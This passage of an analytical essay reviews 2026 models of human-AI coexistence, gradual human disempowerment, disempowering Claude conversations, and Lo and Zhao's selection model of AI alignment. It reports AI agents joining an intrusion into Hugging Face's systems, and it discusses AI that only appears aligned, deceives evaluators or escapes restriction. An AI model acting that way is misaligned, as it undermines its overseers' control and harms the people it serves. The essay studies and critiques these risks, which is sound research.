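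Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. About 52.5 per cent of the runs ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in AI domination and 7 per cent in a state with little benefit. Domination was more common when AI started highly developed. Because the outcome depends on the starting point, these simulations do not meet the theorem's condition for a single equilibrium, so the theorem cannot be used to rule out domination in them.

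Chakraborty chose all the parameters rather than taking them from measurements, doesn't print the baseline values, and describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model. The 40.5 per cent is a share of the starting points tried and doesn't measure how likely AI domination is in the real world.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. Their argument goes roughly like this:

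1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. They also influence them because the systems need human work, thought and cooperation.
3. AI could come to do almost everything that the systems need people for.
4. Organisations that keep people in those roles will lose out to organisations that don't.
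5. As the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
6. Losses in one system cause losses in the others, until people can't command resources or change outcomes.

The second step matters most. To see the difference between the two kinds of influence, suppose a school programme costs a government $5 million and raises pupils' later earnings enough to bring in $8 million in tax. The government has a reason to pay for it whether or not voters care. If AI does most of the work in the economy, so the programme brings in only $1 million, its survival depends on voters.

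Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Workers grow, ship and serve coffee, and their wages let them buy it. If AI replaced those workers, they would lose both their bargaining power and the income that gives companies a reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich, perhaps through state payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. They also describe a worse outcome, in which AI outbids people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

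AI could also make ideas less dependent on human minds. So far, an idea that ruined the communities holding it has tended to disappear with them, but ideas that AI systems passed among themselves would not have this limit. An early hint of this is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models could then easily imitate the character. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it did little harm. Because people posted the conversations, Sydney doesn't show that a cultural pattern can survive without humans.

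States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could provide the revenue, surveillance and force, and it would not refuse on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state can keep serving its people after it finds another source of money. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries, though, whereas a state that used AI for this work might not.

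Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems will not necessarily keep one another in check, because influence between them can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but the state gains economic power over them because they depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes.

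Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system could do exactly what its operator asked. Making individual systems obedient would therefore not be enough, since the operators' own incentives would push people out. (Competition might also favour AI systems that are less aligned with people, which is a separate problem.)

### Early signs in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two people who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They counted people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions didn't fit their values.

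The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what a user truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had written.

| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
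| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The last column may also understate how many people were affected, because few users would return to tell a chatbot that it had misled them.

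Risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. Users usually invited the influence by asking Claude questions such as whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and many seemed to accept the answer as it stood. Some later wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent.

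Claude models did the screening and rating. When the researchers checked the main rater against people, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. The scale has only four levels, which makes this agreement less impressive. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating in all but the severe cases. The figures are better evidence that such conversations occur than of exactly how often they are severe.

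Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so such ratings are a poor test of whether AI leaves people in charge. Developers who train on them could reinforce disempowering behaviour.

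The study can't show whether people are losing wages, votes or control of institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link: before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win while the people in them defer to AI, important work could reflect human values less and less, even though humans still officially do it.

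### Could owners, voters or the law keep control?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a weakness because the process could interrupt itself. Mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next models. The argument that humans lose influence doesn't depend on sudden leaps in AI's ability, but it does depend on AI becoming a good substitute for people almost everywhere. If AI progress stalled while states still needed human police and officials, people would keep much of their leverage.

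Another objection is that AI companies have human owners, who can dismiss a manager or sell a system that stops serving them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological growth, as when the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and the owners of AI would hold the new source of wealth, as the entrepreneurs did. A better reply is that owners may have to hand over decisions they can no longer follow. Even if owners kept control, it would rest mainly with a few people, because most people own little of any AI company.

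Voters might keep control because people don't have to be useful to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and many democracies treat them well, which counts against the idea that states serve only the people they need. But those states also need workers, soldiers and officials, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No state has ever existed that didn't need a large part of its population, so history can't show whether votes alone would be enough, which also makes it hard for Kulveit and colleagues to show that they wouldn't be.

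The law could require a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support rules like this but think they would mostly delay the loss of human influence, since companies would profit by evading them and cautious countries might fall behind. A company could also comply with such a rule while leaving nearly all the decisions to a program. For example, a clerk who has to approve 400 of the program's loan refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

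These objections do more to weaken the claim that people would permanently lose influence than the claim that their influence would become less secure. Owners, voters and courts could resist, but they would have to do so deliberately, without the advantage they now have of being needed.

### Do the plans preserve agency or only its form?

The plans offer different protections against this process:

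| | Reversing decisions | Contesting decisions | Limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Oversight corrects AI that departs from human values | Humans make the ultimate decision | Red lines, and safeguards suited to each stage |
| Chakraborty | AI prefers actions that people can pause or undo | Explanations, records and appeals | AI develops within bounds that people set |
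| Kulveit and colleagues | No specific mechanism | AI output that people can understand, and stronger democracy | Limits on AI's autonomy and on its ownership of assets |

Of these, reversibility is the easiest to preserve in form only. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which emergency patients to treat first. A doctor can overrule any single decision, as Chakraborty recommends. But after fifteen years, the hospital may have no nurses who have ever made these decisions themselves. Staff could still reverse each decision but not the arrangement. The hospital could prevent this by regularly running a ward without the system, but its costs would then be higher than those of a rival that didn't. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

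The right to contest a decision protects a patient's agency if the reviewer can understand the case, disagree with the AI system and change the outcome. If the reviewer always accepts a second AI system's answer, no human is judging the appeal. Chakraborty asks for oversight by developers, employers, regulators and the public, which makes it less likely that a single failure would disable every check. However, these groups might all come to rely on the same few models.

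The largest gap in the plan for conditional mutualism concerns who would enforce limits on AI development. Chakraborty's theorem treats governance as a fixed quantity that keeps everything else stable, while *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes it to governments, which AI is also changing. The plan's principles would preserve real agency if people kept the power to enforce them, but the mathematics gives no reason why they would.

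The co-alignment plan gives people the final decision on values but lets AI help form them. This preserves people's agency as long as they can also form their values elsewhere, such as in families, schools and arguments with one another. If AI mediated all of these, people could make every final decision and still have little influence over the result. Bidirectional alignment has a similar weakness unless people set its limits themselves and those limits apply to the total change in people over many years.

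Kulveit and colleagues take the loss of agency most seriously, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They suggest, among other things, developing AI delegates to represent people in negotiations that are too fast or complicated for humans. A tenant's delegate might win her a lower rent from her landlord's delegate, but if she couldn't follow the negotiation, she would have to trust the delegate as people trust a lawyer, and she might have no human lawyer to ask for a second opinion.

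## A 2026 model of human and AI populations under natural selection

The plans for a lasting partnership rely on people to keep enforcing its terms. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao looked for conditions under which natural selection would help enforce them. In their preprint of 18 November 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI systems compete for the resources to copy themselves, and people can help some systems more than others. In this model, AI's dependence on people is not enough to make it kind, contrary to what Butler thought. Selection favours AI that benefits people only if people help it more than they help its rivals. Even then, the benefit that selection favours may be less than people need to survive.

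Lo and Zhao say that they came up with the idea on their own and used ChatGPT and Claude to extend and check the model and to derive several results. The central formula is short enough to check by hand.

### Instances, lineages and shocks

Each individual in the model's AI population is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference AI model. A bigger system counts as several instances, so the AI population's size measures computing power rather than the number of products. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited policy, such as a model family or the products of one training recipe. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. At three months to a year per cycle, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

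Each instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, and uses them in one of two ways:

- A self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances.
- An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* on a service to people, such as public health work, and the rest on making more instances.

Every lineage has an aligned share *f*, the proportion of its instances that take the aligned action. Later generations inherit *f*. "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, not its internal goals.

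In each generation, a shock such as a flaw in shared software or a power failure has probability *p* of disabling all instances at once. They must then be restored before they can make successors. People can restore an instance, which then has *hH* successors. AI may also be able to restore itself, in which case the instance has *hA* successors.

People try to restore the instances that have helped them, but they make mistakes. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s*, called targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. If *s* is 0.95, people restore 95 of every 100 aligned instances and 5 of every 100 self-directed ones, so *r* is 0.90. If *s* is 0.5, they restore both kinds at the same rate and *r* is zero.

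Alignment cannot survive without this difference. Suppose one AI lineage makes people healthier and richer, and they use their wealth to support all AI systems equally. Its rivals get the same support without spending resources on helping people, so they grow faster and eventually crowd out the helpful lineage.

### Why a mixed lineage can outgrow a pure one

Suppose a self-directed instance has two successors in a normal generation. Alignment costs 10 per cent, so an aligned instance has 1.8. AI can't restore itself, and people restore every aligned instance (with one successor each) and no self-directed ones. Over 20 generations that include one shock, three lineages would do as follows:

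| Lineage | Multiplies in a normal generation by | Multiplies in a shock by | Growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 2.0 | 0 | Extinct |
| Half aligned | 1.9 | 0.5 | About 99,000-fold |
| All aligned | 1.8 | 1.0 | About 71,000-fold |

The self-directed lineage averages the most successors per generation, 1.9 compared with 1.83 for an even mixture and 1.76 for the fully aligned lineage. But populations grow by multiplication, so a single generation with no successors wipes out all earlier growth. The fully aligned lineage is safe but gives up more growth than it needs to for protection. With these numbers, the even mixture does best.

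Lo and Zhao ran a simulation with the same settings and six lineages of equal size. The fully self-directed lineage died out at the first shock. Less aligned lineages became more common during long gaps between shocks, but over 200 generations the half-aligned lineage became the most common.

Biologists call this bet hedging. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a simpler case where each of two actions succeeds in only one of two environments. A lineage then grows fastest if it takes each action with the same probability as the environment in which that action succeeds. For example, if 70 per cent of years are wet, 70 per cent of a plant's seeds should be of a kind that needs rain. Brennan and Lo developed the framework in 2011. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies it to an AI agent's choice between completing a task and obeying rules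 of conduct.

### The aligned share that selection favours

If people give no rewards in normal times, a lineage's long-run growth rate is

*p* log(*hA* + (1 − *s*)*hH* + *f r hH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*))

where *m* is the number of successors a self-directed instance has in a normal generation. As long as *s* is above 0.5, the share that makes this growth rate as large as possible is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

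limited to the range 0 to 1. Each term has a plain meaning:

- *p*/*c* is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping people.
- (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* is leakage, the loss of incentive because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake.
- (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r* is substitution, the loss of incentive because AI can restore itself.

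With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.95, the formula gives:

| *hA*/*hH* | Insurance | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| About 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |

Alignment therefore disappears before AI is even half as good at restoring itself as people are at restoring it. AI could still benefit from human help at that point, but the extra help it would get by being aligned would no longer outweigh the disadvantage of being aligned.

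Targeting also has to be fairly accurate. If AI can't restore itself at all, selection favours some alignment only if *s* is above about 0.74. If *hA*/*hH* is 0.2, *s* has to be above 0.84. Once *hA*/*hH* passes about 0.53, even perfect targeting can't preserve any alignment.

If engineers made AI five times more reliable, so that *p* fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the favoured share given by the formula would drop from 0.45 to about 0.05. Fewer failures are good for everybody in the short term, but they also reduce the advantage AI lineages gain from helping people as insurance against failure.

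Rewards in normal times avoid this problem. Suppose people give the instances they favour an extra *B* successors for every one that a self-directed instance would normally have. Selection then favours full alignment if *r* × *B* is at least *c*, however rare shocks are. In the worked example, *B* would have to be at least about 0.11. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative spreads if the benefit multiplied by the relatedness exceeds the cost. Accurate targeting corresponds to relatedness because it directs the benefit to others that also help.

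### Two ways AI can come to need people less

A lineage could spend resources on repairing itself instead of on helping people. Both are insurance, so selection favours whichever gives more restoration per unit of resources. In the worked example, with *hH* set at 1, alignment gives *r hH*/*c* = 9. If self-repair gives less than 9, the favoured lineage spends nothing on it, and if self-repair gives more, the lineage spends nothing on alignment.

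The favoured share would fall from 0.45 to zero as soon as self-repair became slightly more productive than alignment, so a small technical improvement could cause the switch. The lineage would give up about 4.5 per cent of its normal output for protection both before and after the switch, so people watching how much it sacrificed would see no change. People can delay the switch by targeting more accurately or by offering more restoration.

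The other way needs no new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, each AI gets less as the AI population grows, so *hH* falls and *hA*/*hH* rises. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.05, which gives a favoured share of 0.39. If AI numbers grow fourfold, the ratio rises to 0.2 and the share falls to 0.24. When AI numbers reach about 8.5 times their starting level, the share is zero, even though people are as careful as before and AI is no better at self-repair.

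Alignment disappears permanently if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks can shrink the AI population until each instance again gets enough help to make alignment worthwhile. The ability needed for independent growth can be small. In one of the paper's examples, the AI population grows by half in a normal generation, and shocks come one generation in 20. Nineteen normal generations multiply the population about 2,200-fold, so AI could keep growing if more than about one instance in 2,200 survived each shock without help.

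Dilution matters only for help that people have to ration, such as spare hardware or a technician's time. One software patch can repair every copy of a model, however many there are. Lo and Zhao use this undiluted kind of restoration when they let human and AI numbers affect each other.

### Why people might stop targeting

Finding out which AI systems benefit people takes effort. If the resulting alignment benefits everyone equally, people who make no effort gain as much as those who do. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to contribute too little to public goods.

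The model has two types of people, and each passes its habit on to the next generation. One type targets its help at particular AI systems, at some disadvantage to itself, and the other helps AI systems at random. When the benefits are entirely shared, the targeting type always grows more slowly, so its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

Alignment would disappear while most people were still careful about targeting their help. In the worked example, the favoured aligned share is 0.45 if everyone targets their help with 95 per cent accuracy. It falls to about 0.27 if three-quarters of people do so and the rest help at random, and to zero if only 54 per cent do.

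Targeting can survive if those who do it get some benefit that others don't, but only if enough people do it at the start. More targeting leads to more alignment, which makes targeting more worthwhile. If the share of people who target is below a critical level, both targeting and alignment decline. AI's growing influence can lower that level, because each aligned system then matters more to people. Whether targeting survives can therefore depend on whether AI spreads quickly enough to make it worthwhile before too many people have given it up.

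This part of the model seems more useful as a warning than as a prediction. In the model, human habits spread through differences in population growth, but real people can copy a useful habit in weeks. They can also pay for public goods together. Few diners would inspect a restaurant's kitchen themselves, but a city can tax everyone to employ inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result. A public body that evaluated AI would be one such institution, as long as it stayed competent and independent.

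### How much alignment people need

Selection among AI lineages favours the share that makes AI grow fastest, which may not be enough for people. In the model, human population growth is

*g* + *L*(*f b* − (1 − *f*)*d*)

where *g* is human growth without AI, *b* is the benefit of aligned activity and *d* is the harm of self-directed activity. *L* is AI's influence, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. Setting human growth to zero and solving for *f* gives the share people need when AI's influence is at its greatest:

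required share = (*d* − *g*/*L*)/(*b* + *d*)

If AI's influence can rise without limit, *g*/*L* approaches zero. If benefit and harm are also equal, the required share is one half, so the favoured share of 0.45 is not enough. When *b* and *d* are both 1, people gain 0.45 and lose 0.55 for each unit of influence. While AI is rare, human growth from other causes outweighs this net loss. The human population keeps growing until *L* reaches about ten times *g*, and people could easily conclude in the meantime that AI was aligned enough.

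Better targeting can't close the gap in this example, because the insurance term limits the share to 0.50 even if people never make a mistake. Lowering the cost of alignment, *c*, from 0.10 to 0.05 would close it by raising the favoured share to about 0.95. A small reward in normal times (*B* = 0.02) would also close it, raising the share to about 0.56.

The required share depends heavily on how AI affects people. If self-directed activity does twice as much harm as aligned activity does good, people need two-thirds of AI activity to be aligned. If AI's influence has a ceiling, and *g* is a fifth of the greatest harm AI could do, they need an aligned share of only 0.40, so 0.45 is enough.

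Falling short does not always lead to human extinction. What happens also depends on whether AI can grow without people:

| Can AI outgrow people without their help? | Is the favoured share high enough? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both populations grow |
| Yes | No | AI grows, and human numbers fall towards zero |
| No, because it can't restore itself at all | No | AI can't drive human numbers to zero |

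The calculated share of 0.45 belongs in the last row because it assumes that AI can't restore itself. For that row, Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to restore AI shrinks as their numbers do, so an AI population that harmed people would lose its source of repair. In one simulation, AI grew and people declined until shocks cut the AI population down. People recovered, and AI then began to grow again. AI's dependence on people protects people from extinction here, but not from a disastrous decline.

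If AI can also restore itself, the two populations may end up in a race. More people can provide more restoration, which favours more alignment, which helps the human population grow. A shrinking human population sets off the opposite process. Two simulations began with identical populations and rules but had different shocks. In the first, five shocks during the first human generation slowed AI's growth, and the favoured share passed the required level of 0.32 by the fourth shock. The human population then kept growing. In the second, there was only one early shock, AI grew too fast, and the human population fell towards zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

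Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of shock frequency, cost, accuracy and required share, with no self-restoration and no rewards. The favoured share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of them. The figure rose to 99.7 per cent when they chose more favourable ranges for all four quantities, and to 36.4 per cent when they kept the original ranges but added rewards of *B* = 0.20. They warn that these are not probabilities of survival, since nobody has measured the quantities involved. The 2.4 per cent figure mainly shows that several conditions have to be met at once.

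### Control, and what happens after it

People can also influence AI more directly, by restricting systems they judge to be self-directed. The restriction has to reduce an AI lineage's fitness more than alignment does, or selection will still favour self-direction.

Genuine alignment does best when restrictions are neither too weak nor too strong. Evaluators sometimes penalise systems that really are aligned, and harsher penalties make these mistakes more damaging. Beyond some point, selection favours systems that only appear aligned, or that operate where people can't restrict them. If evaluation is poor enough, no level of restriction will favour genuine alignment, so more accurate evaluation may help more than heavier penalties.

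Alignment that people produced through control also fades if they lose that control and their help doesn't favour aligned AI. Suppose alignment lowers an AI's fitness by 5 per cent, people help AI at random, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one. If shocks are rare, a fully aligned lineage would shrink by about 92 per cent relative to a self-directed one within one human generation.

The decline can be much slower when targeting is more accurate. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or more through the first human generation after control ended, although its final value was between 0.20 and 0.48. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that value. For several centuries, people could mistake the after-effects of control for a stable partnership.

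Control also requires people who can still act without AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao treat this independence as insurance against AI failures. They find that selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of reproduction lost by staying independent. If independence reduces reproduction by 30 per cent and failures occur in 6 per cent of human generations, that share is only 20 per cent. Reliable AI would therefore weaken human control as well as AI's reason to help people. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since nobody has to decide to give up control.

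### Can population growth measure how people are doing?

The model's results depend heavily on its equation for human growth, which tracks only the number of people. A growing human population would count as coexistence even if people were subordinate to AI and had no say over their own future. Population size could also make a good outcome look bad. Birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer, so AI could make people better off and still reduce their numbers.

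The assumption that self-directed activity harms people is also strong. Self-directed instances earn revenue, presumably in part by selling things that customers want. If their activity did people no overall harm, *d* would be zero and people would need no aligned instances. Lo and Zhao say that they specified these effects directly and did not derive them from a model of the economy. The required share of one half is an illustration until someone estimates *b* and *d*.

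### Do instances of one lineage act independently?

Bet hedging works only if some instances of a lineage are aligned while others are not. But copies of one model may all respond to a situation in the same way, and connected agents can coordinate. Lo and Zhao mention an incident in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face's systems. The agents' behavior varied, but they weren't acting independently.

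If all the instances of a lineage acted together, it couldn't hedge within a generation. Selection would then favour either full alignment or none. In the worked example, a coordinated lineage is fully aligned as long as *hA*/*hH* is below about 0.09:

| *hA*/*hH* | Favoured share if instances act independently | Favoured share if they act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 |

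Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain, and it does lower the threshold, from 0.42 to 0.09. But while AI depends almost entirely on people, coordination more than doubles alignment in this example, easily enough to pass the required half. The independence assumption therefore matters, because whether instances coordinate could decide which side of the line people end up on.

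### AI that designs or plans

Instances in the model inherit a fixed tendency and never work out what people will reward. AI systems that design their own successors might not pass on such a tendency. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models such systems, with people deciding which ones get computing resources. In Harris's model, an AI can have little in common with its parent. Reproductive success need not increase over time unless every AI has some chance of producing a line of descendants like itself and that success has an upper limit.

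Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success, selection favours deception along with real ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would be hard to combine with targeted restoration, which requires people to judge which systems have benefited them, because most benefits can't be tested objectively. His model also leaves out AI systems that adjust their designs in response to what people do.

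Self-directed change could make the process much faster. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster than agents that rely on inheritance alone, provided they learn well enough. But if agents pursue a mistaken target, searching more leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. An AI population that searched like this might lose alignment long before the 12 to 45 human generations in the simulations.

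It is less clear whether planning would make AI more helpful. A system that understood its dependence on people might help them even before selection favoured helpful lineages, but it might stop once it could repair itself. The model's formula can't distinguish a system that would stop from one that would keep helping, because both would behave identically while they depended on people.

### Two populations that cannot merge

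As in Chakraborty's model, people and AI instances cannot merge under these equations, because each has successors only of its own kind and neither passes traits to the other.

The model assumes that the two populations remain separate and tests whether cooperation between them lasts. It therefore provides no evidence that they would remain separate, and they can't fuse in it whatever parameter values are used. An AI lineage can uncouple from humans, however, since one that restores itself well enough stops adjusting its behaviour to human help.

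Taking the boundary as given also affects the results for populations that do stay apart. The favoured share depends on *hA*/*hH*, so anyone applying the formula has to decide which restoration is human and which is AI. Suppose AI seems unable to restore itself, but 30 per cent of what people call human restoration is done by AI tools that technicians use. If all of it counts as human, *hA*/*hH* is zero and the favoured share is 0.45. If the tools' part counts as AI, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the favoured share is zero.

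Whether the tools' repair work counts as human restoration or as AI's should depend on who chooses the instances that get repaired. If the technicians can refuse to repair a system that has harmed people, the work is part of human restoration, because people can still target it. If the tools would carry out the repair anyway, it belongs to AI. Cases where a technician approves whatever the tools recommend fall somewhere in between, and the model has no number for them.
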